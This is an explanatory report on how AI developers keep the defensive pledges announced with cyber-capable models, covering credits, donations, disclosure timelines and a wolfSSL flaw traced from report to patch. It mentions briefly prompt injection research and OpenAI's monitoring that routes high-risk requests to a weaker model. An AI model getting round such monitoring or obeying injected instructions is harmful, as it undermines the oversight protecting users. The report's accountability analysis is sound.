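# Follow-through on the defensive programs AI developers announce at model launches

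## What developers promise defenders when they launch a model

A defensive pledge is an AI developer's public promise, made around the launch of a model, to give money, access, work or reporting to the people who protect software and networks. Developers tend to make these pledges when a model could also help attackers. Follow-through means that the developer delivers what it promised for as long as it said it would, and reports the results. These promises can differ widely, as two launches in 2026 show.

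On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and running code. It was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the internal rulebook it uses to rate models by the harm they could enable. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either. It gave the rating as a precaution because the model had passed its thresholds on all three cyber tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The same day, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*,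 2026). API credits are prepaid use of a developer's models, valued at list price, rather than cash.

Anthropic, by contrast, said on 7 April that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic provided the model for defensive work to eleven partner organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations.

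### Why a head start needs fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone crash it, read its data or take control of it. An exploit is a working method of doing so, and a patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaw, and their work looks the same until then. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be about to repair the code or attack somebody who runs it.

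*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made the model better at both patching software flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic had not trained it to write exploits. In early 2026 the company still saw its models as, roughly, good at finding and fixing flaws but bad at exploiting them, a view that quickly went out of date. When models were asked to write exploits for Firefox flaws that the browser's makers had already patched, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. These are the developer's own measurements, but a developer has some reason to play down this skill.

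Carlini and colleagues still expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software and watch for crashes. Security workers once worried that fuzzers would help attackers. They did, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds the crash, and a person must still work out whether an attacker could use it, whereas Mythos Preview can often work that out too. Carlini and colleagues also accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly. Defenders therefore get the model first, so that they can begin repairs before similar models become widely available.

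The value of a head start depends on whether users install patches before attackers find the same flaws. Suppose a defender's model finds a flaw in April and an attacker's model can find it in October. If users have installed a patch by then, the attacker gains little from the discovery. If nobody has acted on the report, the defenders know about the flaw but users are still unprotected. A patch that many users have not installed also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. As Carlini and colleagues put it, "the patch itself is a roadmap to the bug". They gave Mythos Preview 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded. Models like this make slow installation riskier than it already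 was. At the launch, more than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had found were still unpatched.

### One bug, from discovery to installation

CVE-2026-5194, a flaw in wolfSSL, shows what has to happen before a discovery protects anyone. wolfSSL is an open-source code library that encrypts connections. According to Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now*, it is common in small connected devices and is also used in the car, aviation and electricity-grid industries. When a program connects to a server, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. wolfSSL omitted a check on the signatures of some certificates, so an attacker could forge one and pose as a trusted server.

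Anthropic logged the flaw, reported it to the maintainers, and received their acknowledgement all on 26 March 2026, according to its *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. Maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, are often volunteers, but wolfSSL has a company behind it, which may help explain the quick reply.

Anthropic made the report privately, following a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers first and publishes the details after a fix or a set period, commonly 90 days. The delay gives maintainers time to fix the flaw before attackers can read about it, and the deadline keeps them from ignoring the report indefinitely. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) adopts the usual 90 days, but a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more. If attackers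 are already using a critical flaw, the target shrinks to seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

wolfSSL says it fixed the flaw in one day. It released the fix in its next version, 5.9.1, on 8 April, thirteen days after the report. The flaw was then "patched upstream", which means the project had fixed its own code, whether or not users had installed the fix.

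Maintainers usually publish an advisory with a serious fix, telling users which versions are affected and what to install. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one flaw in a worldwide public catalogue, and a GHSA (GitHub Security Advisory) number identifies an advisory on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. wolfSSL reserved its CVE number on 30 March and published the record on 9 April, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) shows. By 14 April the news had reached the open-source security mailing list that Openwall (2026) hosts. Anthropic (2026) notes that one finding may carry both identifiers and that some maintainers ship a fix with no advisory, so counting identifiers is a poor way to count fixes.

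Anthropic credits Claude with discovering this flaw in its own record, but wolfSSL and the CVE record credit Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. A search of the CVE credits for "Claude" would therefore miss one of the most serious flaws in the set.

Anthropic published its account on 2 June, 55 days after the patch, which was slightly longer than its usual wait. On the day of the report, it had also recorded a cryptographic hash in its public disclosure ledger. A hash is a fingerprint of a document that reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone check later that the document has not changed. Anthropic is withholding the original text because it mentions other flaws that are still secret, so outsiders cannot yet check it against the hash.

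The patch still had to reach users' machines. Many Linux users get wolfSSL through a distribution such as Debian, which packages other projects' software and maintains several releases at once. In May 2026 Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* page listed all three releases in ordinary use as vulnerable, with the fix only in the development versions. Debian had classed the flaw as minor, although wolfSSL rated it critical and Red Hat, another distributor, scored it 10 out of 10. In July Debian (2026) announced an update, and its *DLA-4683-1* advisory lists the older release, bookworm, as fixed. The package's maintainer prepared a fixed version for the stable release, trixie, on 5 July and marked it as high urgency (Debian, 2026), but an August copy of the *CVE-2026-5194* page still lists trixie as vulnerable. That may have changed since, but by the time of that copy trixie had gone about four months without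 the fix for a flaw that took one day to repair.

A fixed package protects a device only once it is installed, and a router or car that contains wolfSSL generally needs an update from its manufacturer. None of these records shows how many machines received one. There is also no sign that the delay did harm in the first weeks. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194*, the official record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation as of 21 April.

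The case should not go down as a success for Project Glasswing either. Anthropic reported the flaw twelve days before it announced the project.

### Four kinds of pledge

Developers promise defenders money, free access, partnerships and patching, and a single launch often includes several of these.

Developers may promise money as cash or as API credits. A foundation can use a cash donation to pay a maintainer's wages, but it can spend API credits only on the developer's own models. The $10 million that OpenAI announced in February was all API credits, offered through its Cybersecurity Grant Program to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Whether those teams received and used the credits has to be checked separately.

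Free access lets defenders use a model without paying, usually for a limited time. Anthropic offered it to the 40-odd additional organizations in Project Glasswing, saying that its credits would cover substantial use during the preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Access could therefore continue after the free period, so anyone checking the promise has to check both the free use and the continued access.

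A partnership is a promise to work with named organizations. The eleven launch partners agreed to use Mythos Preview on their own systems and to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. Partnerships are perhaps the hardest kind of promise to judge from outside, because much of the work concerns private code and a company that repairs its own product has no general duty to say which tool found the flaw.

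A developer that makes a patching pledge promises to do some of the work itself. Anthropic says that a human researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before it goes to a maintainer, that it includes a possible fix where it can, and that it tries to agree on a pace before sending one project a large batch. The review matters because a model's raw output consists of candidate findings, which are possible flaws that no person has checked yet, and checking hundreds of them would add a job's worth of work for a volunteer. The wolfSSL maintainers received a suggested patch with the report.

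Promises like these are easy to confuse with claims about safety. Credits are an input that the developer provides. The reports and patches that people produce with them are outputs. The outcome is a change in the world, such as repaired software in use or fewer successful attacks. In the wolfSSL case, the output arrived in thirteen days, but part of the outcome was still missing after four months.

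### Two uses of a pledge in a launch

Anthropic used its April pledge to justify keeping the model from the public and giving it to defenders, who could then make repairs before others had anything similar. A patch therefore supports the restriction much more if users install it before comparable models spread. Withholding the model would keep it from attackers even if the partners fixed nothing, but that is a reason to withhold it from everyone. The pledge has to justify giving it to some people and not others. The arrangement also changes as access widens. On 6 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals and moved the existing Glasswing members into one of them.

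OpenAI's February pledge of $10 million in credits served mainly as a benefit to weigh against risk. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT users, but Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that it delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that monitoring software looks for suspicious activity and sends high-risk requests to a less capable model. The credits would help defenders, which might partly make up for any help attackers get despite these safeguards. OpenAI's launch post did not estimate how many flaws the credits would fix, so readers could not tell how much risk they were supposed to offset.

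OpenAI's February launch also included a trusted access program, which gives vetted security workers models or functions that the developer withholds from the public. The program is therefore both a benefit to defenders and a restriction on everyone else. Goldman adds that under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and that trusted access is one possible safeguard. She does not describe the credits as a safeguard, so OpenAI could apparently have met its own rule without promising them.

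Any defensive pledge, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic have made since 2023 and a few from Meta and Google, raises four questions. Did the developer deliver it? Did it last as long as promised? Did the developer report the results? And would the developer have released the model differently, or to fewer people, without the pledge? Outsiders can largely answer the first three from receipts, program pages and patch records. The fourth concerns a decision inside the company, so they mostly have to infer the answer from what the company published on launch day.

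## Turning an announcement into promises that can be checked

To check whether a developer kept its promises, someone first has to identify them. Launch posts mix promises with product news, test results and hopes, often in the same paragraph. Adherence tracking means recording each promise separately and checking it against evidence on set dates. Identifying the promises mostly takes careful reading, and it is best done on launch day because nobody yet knows which ones the developer will find hard to keep.

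### From a web page to a list

The first step is to save a dated copy of the page, preferably in a public web archive, where other people can confirm the date. Developers edit these pages. Anthropic's Project Glasswing page now opens with a 6 October note about a different program, above the April announcement. Smaller edits are easier to miss. One stored copy of OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) advertises jobs for research engineers and research scientists, while another also lists research managers. That difference is harmless, but a reader without a dated copy could just as easily miss a changed amount or deadline.

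The next step is to split the text into single promises, each of which the developer could keep or break independently of the others. Near the top of the Glasswing page, Anthropic offers $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Further down, Anthropic divides this into $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two security programs within the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts hundreds of open-source projects. Anthropic could pay one amount and not the other, so each needs its own entry. Anthropic does not say how Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF divide their $2.5 million, so that amount gets a single entry.

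Companion pages may contain promises too. In their technical post of the same day, Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic may eventually have to relax its rule that people review every finding before it goes out, and they commit to announcing any such change in advance. This promise can be checked only if Anthropic relaxes the rule, but it still belongs on the list.

Checking a promise requires a record of who owes what to whom, how much, by when, and what evidence would show that the developer delivered. Choosing the evidence before looking for any makes it less tempting to accept whatever the developer later publishes. The recipient's accounts are better evidence of a donation than the donor's blog. For some promises, only the developer could hold the evidence, and this should be recorded from the start.

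The next step is to mark the promise as an input, an output or an outcome. A donation is an input even if the donor describes it as securing the world's software.

The last step is to choose the date of the first check. If the developer set a deadline, the checker uses that. Otherwise the checker has to pick a date and label it as their own choice, because missing that date doesn't make the developer late.

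### What the wording lets a checker conclude

The Glasswing page makes promises of nearly every strength. The firmest, "we've donated", describes a finished act, so anyone can ask the recipient about it on the day of the announcement. But the wording leaves out when Anthropic gave the money, which turns out to matter.

Anthropic also says that it will report publicly "within 90 days". It had not yet done so, but the promise includes a specific act and date, so readers could check whether the report was out by 7 July. The contents are less certain, because Anthropic promises to describe what it has learned, plus whatever fixes and improvements "can be disclosed". A report with little detail could still count as meeting the deadline.

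Anthropic said it "is committing up to $100M" in credits, which sets a maximum but no minimum. It would have kept its word if the partners had used only $5 million. Anthropic also did not say how long the free preview would last. Someone checking the promise can find out how much credit Anthropic gave, but would struggle to show that it was too little.

Anthropic says it "will" work with leading security organizations on practical recommendations but gives no deadline, so it can never be late. "Intend" is weaker. Anthropic intends the work to grow and continue for many months, but if the work had stopped in May, the company could truthfully have said that it had intended to continue. "Potentially" and "might" are the weakest. Anthropic lists seven subjects that the recommendations will "potentially include", from disclosure processes to automated patching, and recommendations that covered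 none of them would break no promise. These possibilities are still worth recording, if only because people may later remember them as promises.

Verb tense can also mislead. In February OpenAI said "we are committing" $10 million in API credits, and by April this had become "we've committed". The second version sounds like progress but still describes only a promise, whereas "we've donated" means the company has handed over money.

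Soft wording is not always evasive. A company that cannot predict how much its partners will use a model has a good reason to write "up to". But the developer chooses the wording, and it risks less when that wording is vague.

### The Glasswing promises, one by one

The table lists eight entries from the announcement of 7 April 2026. Anthropic is responsible for delivering the first seven, but it is unclear who is responsible for the last. "Chosen" marks a date that Anthropic did not set.

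| Promise | Recipient | Due | Kind | Evidence that would show delivery | First check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100M in credits for Mythos Preview | Launch partners and additional participants | During the research preview, length not given | Input | Figures for credits granted and used, ideally with confirmation from recipients | 6 July 2026 (chosen) |
| $2.5M donation | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation | Already made, according to Anthropic | Input | A dated receipt or accounts from the Linux Foundation | At once |
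| $1.5M donation | Apache Software Foundation | Already made, according to Anthropic | Input | A dated receipt or accounts from the foundation | At once |
| Access to Mythos Preview | Over 40 further organizations | Already given, according to Anthropic | Input | Statements from organizations that have used it | At once |
| Report on lessons, fixed flaws and improvements | The public | 6 July 2026 | Output | The report itself | 6 July 2026 |
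| Practical recommendations, written with security organizations | The software industry | No date | Output | A published document that names the organizations | 7 October 2026 (chosen) |
| Details of flaws published only as hashes | The public | After a fix, and within 135 days of each report to a maintainer | Output | Documents that match the hashes | 20 August 2026 (chosen) |
| A possible independent body to continue the work | No one in particular | No date | Output, if it happens | A founding notice | 7 April 2027 (chosen) |

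Anthropic hopes to give defenders a lasting advantage, but none of these entries is an outcome, and the company could deliver all of them without making any particular computer safer.

The entry for access is worded firmly but is hard to check, because Anthropic's announcement did not name the 40-odd organizations. A checker has to wait for them to come forward, and statements from a few would not confirm the total number.

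On the Glasswing page, Anthropic says it will reveal the details of the hashed flaws once a fix is in place, which sets no deadline for a flaw that is never fixed. On a second page, Carlini and colleagues set an outer limit of 90 plus 45 days after Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers. Since Anthropic published both pages on the same day, it seems fair to hold it to the stricter deadline.

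For a flaw that Anthropic reported on launch day, the limit falls on 20 August. A hash still unopened then is not necessarily overdue, because Anthropic may have reported that flaw later, and outsiders might not learn the reporting date until the record is public. They can at least start with a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that lets one computer run several isolated systems. Carlini and colleagues printed the flaw's hash and committed to revealing the flaw, but withheld the program's name because there was no patch.

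Disclosing the record of a flaw and fixing the flaw need separate checks, and Anthropic lists them separately on its public dashboard. A match between a document and its hash shows that Anthropic had that text when it published the hash, but doesn't show that the patch works.

### One sum, several announcements

Developers often announce the same money more than once. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published on 16 April, repeats the $10 million promise from February and names four initial recipients: Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. The names are new evidence about the February promise, but recording the April post as a second promise would wrongly credit OpenAI with $20 million.

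On 7 April, the Apache Software Foundation (2026) announced a $1.5 million gift from Anthropic to support its infrastructure, security and community. FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026) reported that the same gift became seed money for a new program a day later. The foundation hopes to raise $10 million for the program, which will run for at least three years. It began with $1.75 million, including $250,000 from Alpha-Omega. Anthropic also funds Alpha-Omega, so a little of that $250,000 may be Anthropic's money too. Someone reading only the headlines could count the $1.5 million twice or mistake the $10 million target for money in hand. The stated purpose of the gift also changed within a day, so an entry should record what the money was for as well as the amount.

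The $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF is harder to settle. On 17 March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants managed by the same two programs. It listed seven funders, including Anthropic, but GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Google DeepMind to Google, so Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) name five companies in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*. An equal split among the five would be $2.5 million each, which is what AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it gave. Three weeks later Anthropic said it had donated $2.5 million to the same programs.

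That donation may well have been Anthropic's share of the March grant, since "we've donated" would be true of a new donation or one already made. But the equal split of the grant is an inference, and Anthropic could have donated twice. Until a receipt shows two payments, it is safer to record one sum with two announcement dates.

Repetition can also make a promise sound firmer. Anthropic's April announcement has "up to $100M" near the top and a "commitment of $100M" further down. The same thing happens in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, a shorter page about the project, while the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* keeps "up to". A checker should record both versions and hold Anthropic only to the weaker one, but should credit it with giving $100 million only if it shows that it gave that much.

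### Programs and models that change names

A promise can also become hard to trace when the developer renames or replaces what it promised. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) counted the launch partners and the 40-odd other organizations together as "roughly 50 initial partners" and said the project was being extended to about 150 more. The totals are consistent, but someone who read only the June post would not know that Anthropic had originally described two groups. The 150 belong in a new entry, because adding them to the April entry would make Anthropic appear to have far exceeded its original promise.

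By August the model had changed too. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls Mythos 5 the successor to Mythos Preview and launches a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund also needs its own entry, and it should count towards April's credits only if Anthropic says the money comes from those credits.

The tier that Glasswing members joined in October is part of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In April, the program had appeared only in a footnote, which described it as an upcoming route for security workers whose legitimate work would be blocked by a different model's safeguards.

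Anthropic would break the literal wording of its April promise of continued paid access if it withdrew Mythos Preview, even if it offered the same people a better model for less. A more sensible record states what participants were supposed to be able to do and at what price, and lists the model and program names separately. A replacement then counts as delivery if the same people can use something at least as capable on terms that are no worse.

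### Twenty percent of what?

A number doesn't make a promise checkable unless people know what it measures. The clearest example is older and concerns OpenAI's own safety research rather than help for defenders. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, or time on those chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, repeated the figure later that month in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) and said they hoped to solve the problem by mid-2027.

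OpenAI's promise specified a percentage, a purpose and a period, but no unit or schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, May 2024) reported that even the team did not know how to count the 20%. One source said the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

These readings would give the team very different numbers of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The team would be due 20,000 chips every year under the first reading and 5,000 under the second. Under the third, it might be due only 1,000 until mid-2026. If a checker had found the team using 1,000 chips after one year, OpenAI could have been providing a twentieth, a fifth, or all of what it owed.

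Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike had just resigned and written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

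On this evidence, OpenAI broke its promise if it owed the compute to this team at a steady rate. But it had dedicated the compute to a problem rather than to this team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. It also had until July 2027, so in 2024 it could still argue that other teams counted and that most of the compute was yet to come. The wording allows that argument, though it is hard to believe from a company that had just dissolved the team it called its chief research bet.

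In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter dated 22 July, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the promise. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was giving to safety research. This was nearly the right question, but the senators should have asked for the percentage in either case. OpenAI answered that it would uphold its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

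Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then posted that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. That could include safety work on ordinary products, which OpenAI had described in 2023 as separate from the new team's work. His post also left out that the 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023, so readers could no longer tell what it was a share of.

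OpenAI could have made the promise checkable by specifying a unit (such as chip-hours), a yearly minimum, and the teams whose work counted. It would also have had to disclose the size of the original pool or, if that was a trade secret, let an outside auditor see it and confirm the share.

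## Checking grants, donations and credits

A cash donation is usually easier to check than a share of a company's chips. When a developer gives $1.5 million to a foundation, the foundation can confirm the amount, enter it in its accounts and say what it paid for. But most of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defenders is in API credits. A dollar of credits can be worth different amounts to the giver and the recipient, and it leaves much less evidence than a dollar of cash.

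### What a dollar of credits is worth

The list price of credits is what an ordinary customer would pay, and supplying the usage presumably costs the developer less. If a developer spends 40 cents on chips and electricity for every dollar of usage it sells, a pledge of $100 million in credits would cost it $40 million if the recipients used all of them, and less if they didn't. The credits may also be worth less than the list price to recipients. A security team that would have paid at most $20,000 for the same usage gains no more than that from $100,000 in credits. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their costs with their pledges, so outsiders have only the list price to go by.

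Credits also come with restrictions. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) bar recipients from selling credits, transferring them or exchanging them for cash, and limit each grant to the project that OpenAI approved. A developer can also set an expiry date, although these terms contain none. Credits that expire unused cost the developer nothing, but the announced total still includes them.

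The number of tokens a pledge of credits buys depends on the developer's prices. A model searching for flaws reads far more than it writes, so ten input tokens to one output token is a plausible mix. At Anthropic's Mythos Preview prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, ten million input tokens cost $250 and one million output tokens cost $125, so $375 buys 11 million tokens. At that rate, $100 million buys about 2.9 trillion tokens, though other mixes give quite different totals.

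| Mix of tokens | Average price per million | Tokens for $100M |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | $25 | 4.0 trillion |
| Ten input to one output | $34 | 2.9 trillion |
| One input to one output | $75 | 1.3 trillion |
| Output only | $125 | 0.8 trillion |

If one attempt to find a flaw used a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, it would cost $37.50, and $100 million would pay for about 2.7 million attempts, or roughly 53,000 for each of Project Glasswing's 50 or so initial partners. This estimate assumes that Anthropic deducted credits at the published price, but Anthropic set that price for use after the free preview and did not say what rate applied before then. Comparing dollar figures from different years is also risky, because the same pledge buys twice as much work if a developer halves its prices.

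Someone checking a pledge of credits needs to know how many the recipients used, because a developer can grant credits to an organization that never uses them. The developer will normally have this figure, since it meters usage to bill customers, and it could publish a total without naming the recipients. Each recipient can see its own usage, but everyone else has to rely on the developer or the recipients to report it.

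### OpenAI's first million

OpenAI launched its $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023 and set no deadline for spending the money. It planned to award the money in increments of $10,000, as API credits, direct funding or an equivalent, which allowed for at most 100 grants. It ruled out offensive-security projects and gave priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their work.

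A year later, OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reported more than 600 applications and described eight of the projects the company had funded, without giving the grant amounts. At least two had produced something other people could use. Mithril Security had published code and a white paper on running AI models so that even the provider's administrators cannot see users' data. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an individual grantee, had created a workshop and a starter kit that taught journalists, investigators and others how to use language models.

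OpenAI described most of the university projects as work in progress. David Wagner's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, was developing defenses against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. OpenAI said it was working with the lab to make its models more trustworthy, but cited no paper or tool. Researchers usually thank their funders in their papers, so the lab's later papers are the natural place to look for results, but an acknowledgment would not show how much of the work OpenAI's grant had paid for.

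Three of the eight projects, including Wagner's, aimed to secure AI systems themselves. The other two were Mithril's and a Dartmouth project to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data. Such work helps other defenders, but it also helps OpenAI protect its own products.

The startup CoGuard provides the most detail about a single grant. It makes software that detects misconfigurations, which are wrong or missing settings that can let intruders in. BetaKit's *CoGuard received funding from OpenAI’s Cybersecurity Grant Program* quotes its chief technology officer, Albert Heinle, as the source for when CoGuard got into the program (December 2023) and received its money (February 2024). CoGuard used the grant to test whether OpenAI's models could help it write and update its detection rules. Heinle told BetaKit that the project was successful, though outsiders have only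 his word for that, and he would not say how much OpenAI had paid.

The most useful count comes from OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025), which reports that the company had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 research initiatives, so fewer than 3% of applications succeeded. It does not report how much OpenAI had spent. If each project received at least one $10,000 increment, the total was at least $280,000. If OpenAI had spent exactly the $1 million it pledged, the average grant was about $36,000. So after 21 months, OpenAI might have delivered the whole pledge or little more than a quarter of it.

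In the same post, OpenAI introduced microgrants of API credits for quick experiments. Microgrants will make a simple count of awards even less informative, because each would count the same as a full research grant.

OpenAI's two progress posts describe only eight of the 28 projects, although it had permission to list them all. Under the program terms, every participant agrees that the company may use their name, project title and a brief description in its promotional material. The terms don't require grantees to report their results, but OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, a form that was still online in July 2026, asks applicants how they will make their results available. The form also mentions "thousands of applications in previous rounds", which indicates demand for the grants, but gives no newer count of awards.

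### Ten million dollars, all in credits

In February 2026, OpenAI promised $10 million, ten times the size of its original 2023 fund. The new commitment was entirely in credits, whereas the 2023 fund could also pay cash. OpenAI named four recipients in April. Socket and Semgrep work on securing the outside code that programs depend on, and Calif and Trail of Bits research vulnerabilities.

Socket confirmed its award the same day. Gooding (2026), in *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program*, explains that the company uses OpenAI's models to examine new open-source packages as they are published, and that it once identified a malicious package within six minutes. That detection was useful, but it should not count as a result of the grant because it happened before the award. Gooding also notes that Socket had been investing in this approach before the program existed.

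Socket was already using OpenAI's models, so the credits may partly have paid for usage that it would otherwise have bought. It could probably have afforded to, since it advertises on its website a $60 million funding round that valued the company at $1 billion. But Gooding says the partnership will extend the use of advanced models across Socket's products, including its patches for known flaws. Socket's spending on the models before and after the award would help show how much usage the credits added. This matters less for a volunteer maintainer, who probably wouldn't have paid for the usage at all.

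Gooding calls the grant program new, although it was almost three years old. The mistake is understandable, because the $10 million is effectively a second fund with the same name. The two funds need separate entries, or the 28 projects from the first could be counted as evidence that OpenAI was delivering the second.

Neither company said how much Socket received. The four named recipients are good evidence that OpenAI had started giving out the $10 million, but it did not say how much it had awarded in total or when it expected to finish.

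### Anthropic's $4 million in cash

Anthropic's donations are much easier to confirm. The Apache Software Foundation confirmed its $1.5 million and said the money would help fund build systems, security processes, project services and community support.

The evidence for the $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF is a little weaker. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, repeated the figure on 7 April and said the money went through his organization. But he did so in a post promoting Project Glasswing, in which the foundation is a partner, and he gave no date for the payment.

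Anthropic probably did pay, but it may have committed most of the money before the Mythos Preview launch. If the $2.5 million was its share of the March grants, only the $1.5 million for Apache was new in April. The recipients would be no worse off, but less of the money could be credited to the launch.

OpenAI also contributed to the March grants. AWS named OpenAI and Anthropic as new members of Alpha-Omega, and if the five companies paid equal shares, each gave $2.5 million. That would be more than OpenAI's entire original grant fund, and someone who checked only OpenAI's own program would miss the contribution.

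The effects of the donations are harder to establish because Alpha-Omega pools money from several companies, so nobody can trace a particular repair to one donor. Alpha-Omega has, however, reported what its grants pay for. The Linux Foundation (2026) counted more than 70 grants worth over $20 million by March, and AWS lists some of the results from 2025. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, fixed two high-severity flaws, and the FreeBSD Foundation moved its operating system to a newer version of the encryption library OpenSSL, which will be supported until 2030. These results predate the March 2026 grants, so Anthropic's money did not fund them, but they show what kind of evidence to expect when Alpha-Omega reports on 2026.

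Cash can also pay for work that credits cannot, such as the time a maintainer spends reading reports. In the Linux Foundation announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, warned that grants alone would not solve the problem that AI tools were causing for open-source security teams. He said that OpenSSF had people and resources to help overworked maintainers sort through the growing number of AI-generated reports. Credits help people produce more of these reports, though they can also help with the sorting if a model does some of it.

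### Anthropic's credits

Anthropic's announcement pledged up to $100 million in credits but gave no figure for their use, since the project had only just begun. The results Anthropic gave six months later measured vulnerabilities found rather than credits used. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July.

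This count suggests that the partners used the model heavily, but it doesn't establish how much of the $100 million pledge Anthropic delivered. If the partners had used the full amount to find those flaws, each would have cost about $775. But the count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and CNA reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which would lower the cost per flaw to $155 or less. The partners may also have used far less than $100 million, or paid for some usage themselves.

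Anthropic made another credit pledge in June, offering up to $15 million to state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States. StateScoop reported that smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each. At that maximum, the credits would cover 150 smaller governments if larger ones received nothing.

The Defender Advantage Fund followed on 21 August. Anthropic said it "will provide $35 million in credits" to organizations that help open-source maintainers. This wording is firmer than April's, which said "up to". The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work in ways other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports the same terms but relies on Anthropic's announcement, so it adds no evidence that anyone has received credits.

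Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants and share details of the first recipients "in the coming weeks". It does not appear to have named any by 9 October, seven weeks later. The phrase sets no exact deadline, but most readers would probably have expected names by then. Anthropic may have awarded the grants without announcing them.

It is also unclear whether the $35 million is new. Anthropic said the fund "builds on" its earlier donations and credits, which suggests the money is additional, but it did not say whether the fund could draw on credits left over from April. Knowing how much of the $100 million Anthropic's partners had used would make any overlap easier to judge.

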